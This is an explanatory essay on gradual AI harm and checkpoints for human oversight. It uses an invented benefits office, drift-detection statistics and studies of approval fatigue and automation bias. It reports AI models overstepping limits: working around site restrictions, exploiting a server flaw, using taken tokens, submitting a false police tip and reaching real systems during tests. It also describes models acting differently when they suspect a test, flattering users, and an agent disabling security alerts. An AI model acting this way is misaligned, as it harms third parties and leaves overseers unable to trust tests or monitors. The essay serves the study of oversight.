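# Checkpoints for human intervention in gradual AI-driven harm

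## Gradual harm from AI and the points where people can intervene

Gradual harm from artificial intelligence builds up through many small changes in how people and organisations use AI systems. For example, a bank starts using software to rank loan applications, and some years later the software decides them and the loan officers have moved on to other work. Each change may be sensible when someone makes it. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study such sequences because many of them across a society might leave people worse off in ways that nobody chose and nobody can easily correct. A *gradual pathway* is a sequence of small changes that adds up to serious harm although no single step is alarming.

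Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe dealt with faster scenarios, such as a very capable system seizing control. Chin (2025) compared sudden and gradual catastrophes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. In the sudden version, a single system acts, its release leads directly to the damage, and the place to intervene is early, by halting development before the system exists. In the gradual version, many systems and many people interact, and nobody intends the result. The starting hazard is AI that is good at many jobs, which most people want, so Chin places much of the protective work later, in how society absorbs the technology.

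Chin draws a parallel with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values within minutes. The move to automated trading had taken years, so the crash shows that a slow build-up can end in abrupt damage. The parallel is loose, because prices recovered in under half an hour and nobody lost any lasting authority.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

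*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that AI could cause harm gradually. The title refers to humans slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, governments and cultures now serve human wants reasonably well for two reasons. People act deliberately to influence them, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks cannot safely treat all of them badly, whatever its rulers would prefer. The researchers think people underrate this second influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

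AI could remove institutions' dependence on people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people, but AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. Once institutions need less human labour and thought, both kinds of human influence over them weaken, and what they produce can drift away from what people want. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI systems may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

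AI could gradually weaken people's influence over the economy by replacing their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and payments to workers have stayed near 60% of output for more than a century. What people buy with their wages influences what firms make. If AI does the work, workers lose that income and have less influence over production. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through state payments, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions, and growth figures could look excellent throughout. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

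Culture depends on people to spread ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to vanish with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on cultural material would loosen that limit. The paper's small early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

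States need people to pay taxes, to serve as police and soldiers, and to run the administration. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use discretion in applying rules. Rentier states, which live on oil income more than on taxes, already depend less on their citizens for revenue, and their governments answer less to them as a result.

These systems can check one another, as when a state regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence can run either way. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, poverty falls, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Competition and other incentives also push firms, governments and individuals to use AI at the same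 time. No AI system has to plot anything for this process to end with humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", possibly permanently.

Some steps of this argument are better supported than others. The output figures show that the economy now depends on human work and spending, but not that it serves people because of this dependence rather than because of law, habit or the vote. Rich states support pensioners and severely disabled people whose labour they do not use, which suggests that votes and laws have an effect of their own. A defender of the argument could answer that those laws come from states that still needed most of their citizens. No evidence so far settles the question, and the last step, which predicts a permanent loss, is a conjecture about conditions that have never existed.

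### Two neighbouring accounts

In a widely read 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could cause a slow catastrophe. He argued that trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for goals like helping Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so progress on measurable goals outpaces progress on the others. In his scenario, police forces get better at lowering reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. People fix the measures for a while, until the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning. Christiano thought there might be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

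The second half of the post describes a different danger, which is that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would behave well for as long as doing so earned them more influence. Their influence could grow gradually until society could no longer manage without them, and then many could suddenly fail or defect together during a war or a serious cyberattack.

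*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also focuses on sudden endings. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes a collapse. In her example, set in 2040, fabricated media have eroded trust, insecure household devices have given attackers a way in, surveillance has spread, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven attack then takes down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

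Christiano, Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh all argue that catastrophe does not require a single rogue machine, but they differ on the cause. Christiano describes what happens if engineers fail at *intent alignment*, which means building systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment can occur even when every system does exactly what its operator asks. The disruptions Kasirzadeh describes include deliberate misuse by criminals and governments. In her account, collapse requires a trigger, whereas disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it does not.

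These differences affect whether people could notice the harm in time. In Kasirzadeh's account, there would be incidents to count, and she proposes a network of sector-by-sector monitors that share data, much as financial regulators track risk across banks. Monitoring would be less reliable in Christiano's account, because the AI systems have learned to improve the indicators that monitors would consult. In the relative disempowerment Kulveit describes, the figures could be both accurate and favorable without showing who was making the decisions.

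Researchers also disagree about how long the gradual phase would last. In the discussion under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that halfway conditions are unstable, because people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who could no longer repair it would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano partly agreed. He described the slow phase as "the last moments where we could have actually done something", and accepted that it might look brief to an onlooker, with an outright takeover following in perhaps a year or so. In that case, an institution that reviews its AI systems annually might have only one review in which to intervene.

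### When handing over decisions becomes dangerous

*Delegation* means letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, a decision that a person used to make. It is not harmful in itself, since people delegate to accountants and autopilots and are usually better off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats deference to an assistant as neither a problem in itself nor proof that the user has lost power.

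*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes heavy delegation to AI from permanent disempowerment by whether people can recover. People who delegate a great deal may still have the right to decide, something to replace the system with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Their disempowerment is permanent only if they have lost these as well. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Christiano described how that might happen. Once society has handed most of its work to a vast AI workforce, it has no other way to get the work done, and the workforce is powerful enough to block a reversal. The concern is therefore harm that people cannot later correct. A poor decision that an office can find and reverse next month is a different kind of problem from a slightly better decision that it can never revisit.

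### What a checkpoint requires

A *checkpoint* is a point where someone can observe and judge what a system does, and has the authority and practical ability to change it. All four conditions are necessary, for reasons described in research on human oversight.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a repeating loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A fault at any stage can break the loop. Sensing fails when the data are biased or late, decision-making fails when the people responsible are paralysed or rigid, and intervention fails when it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

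*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes what a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively. The overseer must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it, and must have enough causal power to make a relevant difference. Merely watching is not enough, and neither are "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does nothing or a workplace that ignores objections by default. The overseer also needs self-control, which a job too dull to hold anyone's attention can take away, and fitting intentions, since someone who does not want to find faults will miss most of them.

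Causal power at a checkpoint is divided into authority and ability because organisations often grant one without the other. A supervisor may have the right to suspend a system but no staff to take over its work, while an engineer may be able to switch it off in seconds but lack permission. The supervisor has *formal authority*, the right to decide, without *real authority*, actual control over what happens.

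### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office illustrates these points. It has 100 caseworkers and receives 10,000 claims a month, so each caseworker decides about 100. The office adopts AI in three stages. At first, the system suggests an outcome and a caseworker decides. Later, the system decides and a caseworker approves, which is known as having a *human in the loop*. In the last stage, the system decides alone and staff spot-check 200 claims a month, or one in fifty, which would take two people working at the old pace.

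The invented office has seven possible checkpoints, and each changes character as the stages go by.

| Checkpoint | AI suggests, caseworker decides | AI decides, caseworker approves | AI decides, staff spot-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before adoption | Managers approve an aid for caseworkers | Managers approve a change in who decides | Managers approve an end to case-by-case approval |
| Review of each decision | A caseworker works through every claim | A caseworker sees every decision and can reject it | Staff see 200 decisions in 10,000 |
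| Monitoring of totals | Refusals, delays, and how often caseworkers depart from the suggestion | Refusals, delays, and the share of AI decisions that caseworkers change | Refusals and delays; changes in the sample only |
| Periodic review | Reviewers compare suggestions with human decisions | Reviewers need fresh human decisions for comparison | Reviewers need the same, from staff who rarely decide claims |
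| Appeal | A second person rereads a colleague's decision | A person rereads what a colleague approved | The appeal officer may be the first person to read the claim |
| Shutdown | Work continues almost as before | Work slows while caseworkers decide again | 10,000 claims a month wait for someone to decide them |
| Return to human work | Caseworkers never stopped | Caseworkers know the claims but are out of practice | The office must find and train staff |

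Formal authority is the same in every column because the invented office keeps the legal right to decide claims and switch the system off, but its practical ability to use that right shrinks. Approval before adoption is also easy to skip. It should happen three times, but if managers treat the second and third stages as changes to software settings, the most important decision in the sequence is never discussed at a meeting.

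Even a well-run office monitors only its own work. If a thousand offices each made the same reasonable move, every local checkpoint could work properly and the wider shift that worries Kulveit and colleagues could still happen without anyone examining it. Military planners face a similar problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have already ceded their authority.

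Checkpoints also serve three different purposes, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. Suppose that in the third stage an update makes the invented office's system wrongly refuse 1% of all claims, or 100 a month, and that the office finds out after six months. *Detecting* the fault means learning that it exists. *Halting* it means suspending the system or withdrawing the update, which protects future claimants but does not help the 600 people already wrongly refused. *Reversing* it means finding those 600 among 60,000 decisions, reopening their claims and paying what the office owes them, although back payments would not restore the home of anyone evicted in the meantime. At the old pace, rechecking every decision would occupy all 100 caseworkers full time for six months, assuming the office still employed them. Checking only the refusals would take less time, if the records were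 good enough.

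## Detecting slow change in monitoring data

The faulty update in the invented benefits office took effect on a single day, so a graph of refusals would have shown a jump, which a fault that grows a little each month would not produce. Suppose the office has reached its last stage, where the system decides alone, and the office now checks those decisions more carefully. Each month staff redo 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, which occupies ten people at the old pace. They decide each claim without seeing the system's answer, then compare the two. At first 2% of the system's decisions are wrong. Then claimants' circumstances slowly change in ways that the system handles badly, and the error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, so each month has five more wrong decisions than the last.

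### Why ordinary alarms miss a slow rise

The error rate varies by chance from sample to sample, and the *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. For a sample of 1,000 decisions and a true error rate of 2%, it is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.44 percentage points. An ordinary month might show 1.6% or 2.4%, so nobody could distinguish a monthly rise of 0.05 points from chance variation.

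A common rule is to raise an alarm when a figure is three standard errors above the value it is compared with, which chance alone would cause about once in 740 months. Many managers would compare it with the previous month's figure. Since both samples vary by chance, the standard error of the difference is larger, about 0.63 points, so an alarm requires a jump of nearly 1.9 points. The underlying difference between consecutive months is only 0.05 points, however long the rise continues.

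Comparing each month with the average of the previous six months barely helps. The middle of that period is three and a half months back, so the underlying gap is 0.175 points, while an alarm requires about 1.4. On the *expected path*, which is what the samples would show without chance variation, neither comparison ever raises an alarm. After five years the system would be getting 5% of claims wrong, or 500 a month, and both gaps would be the same size as in the first year.

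The office does better if it keeps the original 2% error rate as its reference. Three standard errors above 2% is 3.33%, and the expected error rate crosses that limit in month 27. By then the system has made about 1,890 more wrong decisions than it would have at the original rate.

### Adding up small excesses

A *cumulative sum chart*, which factories have used for quality control since the 1950s, can find the same rise sooner because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. The office keeps a running total:

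S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + z_t - k)

Here t is the month number, S_t is the total at the end of that month, and S_{t-1} is the previous month's total, starting at zero. z_t is the month's excess over the 2% baseline in standard errors, so a month at 2.44% has a z_t of 1. The office subtracts an allowance k, set at 0.5, every month so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. Taking the maximum with zero stops the total from going negative, because a negative total built up over a long run of good months would delay detection of a later rise. The office investigates when the total passes an alarm level, here 5.

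On the expected path, the total stays at zero for four months because the monthly excess is smaller than the allowance. In month 5 the excess reaches 0.56 standard errors and the total rises to 0.06. The total is 2.1 by month 10 and reaches 5.7 in month 14, which sets off the alarm. The error rate at that point is 2.7%, which would look unremarkable in any single sample. By then the system has made about 525 extra wrong decisions. The earlier alarm gives the office a chance to prevent the other 1,365 that would have followed before month 27.

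| Rule in the invented office | Alarm on the expected path | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard errors above the previous month | Never | About 60 years |
| Three standard errors above the last six months | Never | About 60 years |
| Three standard errors above a fixed 2% | Month 27 | About 60 years |
| Two standard errors above a fixed 2% | Month 18 | Under 4 years |
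| Cumulative sum, alarm level 5 | Month 14 | Nearly 80 years |
| Cumulative sum, alarm level 3 | Month 12 | About 10 years |

The false-alarm figures assume that chance variation follows a bell curve. Counts of rare errors are somewhat skewed towards high values, so false alarms would be more frequent than the figures suggest. Chance can also make the alarms come earlier. A single unlucky sample can cross the fixed limit, and there is about an even chance of this happening by month 16. The cumulative alarm also comes earlier, but by less, so in practice its lead over the fixed limit would be a few months rather than thirteen.

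A single chart would give a false alarm only every 80 years, but one chart is rarely enough because it can't show whether the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose the whole rise fell on a twentieth of the claimants, such as people with irregular earnings. Their error rate would be 16% when the overall rate was 2.7%, and the overall chart would look the same as if the errors were spread evenly. To catch this, an office might run twenty charts for different groups. Together they would give a false alarm about every four years with an alarm level of 5, and about every six months with a level of 3. If staff rechecked another 1,000 claims after each alarm, the work would take ten people a month, and after several false alarms they might stop taking the alarms seriously. Each group's chart would also use far fewer claims, so it would take longer to detect the same rise.

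The allowance can also keep the chart from detecting a small, lasting increase in errors. With k at 0.5, the chart subtracts 0.22 percentage points every month. If the error rate rose by 0.2 points and stayed there, 20 more people a month would receive wrong decisions, but the chart's expected path would never reach the alarm level. A smaller allowance would catch this increase but would cause more false alarms unless the office also raised the alarm level.

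Detection time also depends on sample size. With the earlier spot check of 200 claims a month, the standard error is about 1 point, so the expected path reaches the fixed limit in month 60 and triggers the cumulative alarm in month 24.

### Keeping the baseline fixed

A *baseline* is an earlier state used for comparison with later measurements, and a *shifting baseline* is one that moves with the thing it should measure. The six-month average is a shifting baseline by design, but offices can also create one by accident. Suppose managers review the system every January, accept the current error rate as normal, and restart the cumulative sum at zero. On the expected path, the sum reaches only 3.7 in twelve months before it is reset, and the next year's sum also stays below 5. Errors could therefore rise from 2% to 5% in five years without triggering an alarm, despite a sound statistical method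 and an annual review.

The office also needs an accurate baseline. If it relied on a single month's sample and that month happened to show 2.44%, all later months would look better on the chart than they were, and the alarm would come around month 24 instead of month 14. A year of samples, or 12,000 decisions, would reduce the standard error of the baseline to about 0.13 points. The best time to collect comparable figures on human decisions is before the handover, while caseworkers still decide claims every day.

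Some changes justify a new baseline. If parliament rewrites the eligibility rules, last year's error rate may no longer be a fair standard. The office can start a second chart and keep the old one running, so that the change of standard remains a deliberate decision that someone can defend.

AI developers face a similar problem when they compare one model with the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which describes how the company checks whether models behave as intended, explains that these comparisons are difficult because users, tasks and settings change. One of OpenAI's methods is to have each model continue a fixed set of past conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed.

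The invented office could do something similar by keeping 1,000 old claims with agreed answers and running them through every new version of the system. That test would reveal a bad update within days, but it would miss the slow rise in this example because only the claims have changed. The office also needs fresh samples to detect changes in the claims.

### When people like the harmful answers

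Staff at the benefits office can redo a claim to find out whether the decision was right, but few conversations with an AI assistant can be checked this way. If someone asks whether to leave a partner, nobody has a correct answer to compare the assistant's reply with, so a company that wants to monitor such conversations has to decide what counts as harm.

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, was the first large study to attempt this. Its researchers, two of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

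- *Reality distortion* means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In some conversations Claude agreed that coincidences and technical glitches proved a coordinated surveillance campaign.
- *Value judgment distortion* means that the user hands moral judgment to the assistant. Claude told some users that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic" and that they should leave.
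- *Action distortion* means that the assistant largely takes over actions that express the user's values. Some users asked for every line of their romantic messages, including how many hours to wait before sending them.

The researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, since a transcript seldom shows what someone believed or did afterwards. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe kind was reality distortion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

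The rate varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. A company that tracked only the overall rate could see it fall because more programmers had signed up, even though conversations about relationships were as risky as before.

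These rates depend on the model that did the rating. Its ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have reached the next stage. The percentages are therefore more reliable as evidence that severe cases are uncommon and concentrated in personal matters than as an exact count.

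Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. The researchers treat these as minimum figures because they could count a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Users who regretted a message sometimes came back to say so. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it and had no reason to complain, so a monitoring system that relies on complaints will miss them.

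The study also looked for a trend in conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over that year, particularly after May 2025. Two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, came out around then, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more and asked it more personal questions. The group being measured could change, as the office's claimants did, and the researchers had no fixed set of conversations with which to separate a change in the models from a change in the users.

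In the same feedback data, users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Someone who wants a suspicion confirmed may be pleased when the assistant confirms it. If such conversations became more common, a company's satisfaction figures could improve.

Ratings also influence what developers build. Developers often train a *preference model*, a program that scores possible answers in place of a human judge, and then train the assistant to score well. The researchers tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion. This danger has also appeared in practice. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model flattered users too much.

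A more innocent explanation for high ratings, acknowledged in the study, is that they might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Some people who ask for a script know what they are doing and would defend the choice a year later. Users give a thumbs-up within minutes, so it can't distinguish these people from those who will regret the choice. Asking the same users again after some weeks would be a better test, though people who still believed something false would probably still be satisfied.

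Satisfaction would also be a poor warning sign in the invented office. In month 27 the system makes 135 more wrong decisions than it did at the start. Even if all 135 claimants went from satisfied to dissatisfied, satisfaction would fall by only 1.35 percentage points, and quicker replies to other claimants could easily outweigh that. Claimants whom the system wrongly approves will be satisfied until the office asks for the money back. The override rate, the share of AI decisions that human reviewers change, has a similar weakness because it falls both when the system improves and when reviewers stop paying attention.

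### How long detection takes

Even a harmful act that leaves a complete record can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude could not complete its task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model used a flaw it found in a university's server to run commands there. Another took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally cost money.

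The case with the clearest dates involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It opened a police site that collects information about unsolved murders and submitted a tip from someone who supposedly remembered seeing a person matching the description. Search Engine Journal notes that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't cover submitting forms.

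Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The model had sent it 72 days earlier. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company informed the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police did not know about the tip until then, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

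The spam filter prevented the harm before anyone had detected it, so nobody in Philadelphia had any reason to ask where the tip came from, and the testing process that produced it kept running. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents generally start when a developer discovers the incident, so they could have shortened only the last nine days of the delay.

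Earlier in the year, Anthropic had taken longer to detect more serious incidents. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In its first disclosure, in July, Anthropic dated the earliest of three incidents to April. It had begun reviewing transcripts, the written records of what a model does, on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day.

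A fourth incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which models also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August because they were gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained an incident from January, roughly seven months earlier.

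In these cases, staff were slow to look at the transcripts, which had existed from the first day. They halted the tests within hours of reading the relevant ones in July. An earlier or broader search might have helped, but more logging would not have.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the method works, but four known cases are too few to show how many unknown ones it would miss. Claude is also from the same model family as the models under review.

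If each incident took up one transcript, a random monthly sample of 1,000 from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 120,000 chance of including any of the four. Slow change poses the opposite problem, because each decision may look ordinary and only the total is wrong. A search for alarming transcripts would not have found the benefits office's extra errors, since a wrong refusal looks much like a right one until somebody redoes the claim.

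Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that new automatic measures blocked every reported case in the company's test. This is a modest test because the company already knew about those cases.

### When a system suspects that it is being tested

Some developers would rather find problems in tests than in use, where the problems could harm people. Tests are informative only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. OpenAI warns that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour to match what the evaluator seems to want. The results could then overstate or understate how often it would misbehave in real use.

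The size of the error depends partly on how often the model suspects a test. A hypothetical model might break a rule in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 5% when it does not. If it suspects half of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 3%. If a later version has the same two rates but suspects 95% of its tests, they will measure 1.2%. This would look like a large improvement, although both versions would break the rule 5% of the time in ordinary use if they suspected no tests there.

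Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company had expected the opposite. The difference seems to come partly from the models' assumptions about a test's purpose. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the results were useful for ranking models even where they gave the wrong rate of compliance. A ranking might be enough for a benefits office choosing between two systems, but an office deciding whether it can stop checking individual decisions needs to know the rate.

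A fixed baseline also becomes less reliable when models can tell they are being tested. OpenAI observes that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next, because newer models are better at noticing inconsistent details. Developers can therefore keep a test the same and still measure something different. Reusing real conversations reduces this problem but does not remove it. When a model uses tools in such a test, another program has to simulate the replies, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

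Developers also monitor models during real work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before release, describes the usual method, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning and blocks harmful steps. In AISI's technical paper on the subject, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the model properties that make this possible. They report that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a reviewing model becomes less able to catch misconduct, the number of recorded incidents can fall while the real number rises.

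An AI agent can disable a monitor through an ordinary misunderstanding. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. An alarm may be silent because it is disabled or because nothing has triggered it, so someone has to check periodically that it still works. The invented office could do this by adding a few deliberately wrong decisions to the monthly sample and seeing whether staff catch them.

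The office's monthly sample avoids the problem of test awareness. Staff choose the 1,000 claims at random after the system has decided all 10,000, so the system cannot predict which decisions they will check. However, every error they find has already affected a real claimant. Sampling works best for faults common enough to appear in 1,000 claims and mild enough for the office to put right afterwards. The office still needs to test for rare and severe faults before the system goes into use, and the results will be harder to trust if the system can detect that it is being tested.

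## Human review of individual AI decisions

In the middle stage of the hypothetical benefits office, a caseworker approves each AI decision before it takes effect and can stop an error before it affects anyone. Monthly sampling finds errors only after they have affected someone.

To catch an error, the caseworker has to notice that a decision needs a closer look, understand the case, form an independent view of it and be free to reject the decision. An error gets through if any of these fails, so modest weaknesses compound. If a reviewer managed each of the four in 80% of cases, and the failures were unrelated, they would stop only 41% of errors.

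### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Engineers ran into this problem long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to watch them. Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. The computer is faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, that same judgment is a poor test of the results, which is why Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task".

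Human attention is also limited. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators write down the readings to stay alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working.

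Operators who ran a plant by hand knew what it was doing and what it was about to do. Researchers now call this *situation awareness*. It took time to build, so operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer lacks this awareness. The computer may even have masked the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

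A benefits claim is easier to supervise than a chemical plant because the file does not change while someone reviews it. But a caseworker who handled the claim from the start would remember that the claimant had phoned twice about a missing payslip, while an approver sees a summary and a proposed outcome. AI *agents*, which carry out a series of actions such as editing files or sending messages, are more like the plant because they keep acting while the person tries to catch up.

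### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many requests for approval. Agents that write and run code often ask permission before each action, and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

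The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so programmers working on their own projects might be more careful. Low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, though, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study while switching the default from manual approval to an automated check that blocks risky actions. That check stopped 89% of the same commands.

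The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Using both would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

Human reviewers also can't notice an action they aren't shown. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year. With Claude set to "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approved an action without telling the user, and in one case it let Claude create an email draft. A draft does no harm, but a user who chose that setting would wrongly believe they were being asked to approve every action first.

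### Understanding the case

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) compared errors that are visible on the page with errors that only someone who knows the rules can spot, in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

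Participants caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the definitions, although these were at the bottom of every screen. Another figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

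Trained caseworkers would know their own rules better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so the percentages do not apply to the invented office. The pattern is still worrying. An ordinary computer program could catch many mistyped incomes, but the office wants a person to catch claims where the system has misapplied a rule about irregular earnings, and a quick reader is likely to miss that kind of error.

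### Forming an independent view

A reviewer who understands the case may still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward the first figure they saw.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, half of them under a time limit. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The rate at which experts who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer was about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies in other medical fields. The AI also made the experts more accurate overall, so a hospital that rejected it because of these errors would probably make more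 mistakes.

Researchers often measure the pull of a suggestion as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate - first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate - first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice they receive. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. An expert who first puts the share of tumour cells at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, but one study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI found 0.54. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure. Hurried experts did not abandon correct answers more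 often, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth.

A weight near 0.5 can be sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. It becomes a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. In an experiment for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the Commission's own account (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The choice of system therefore affected the outcome, and the professionals did not correct for a discriminatory one.

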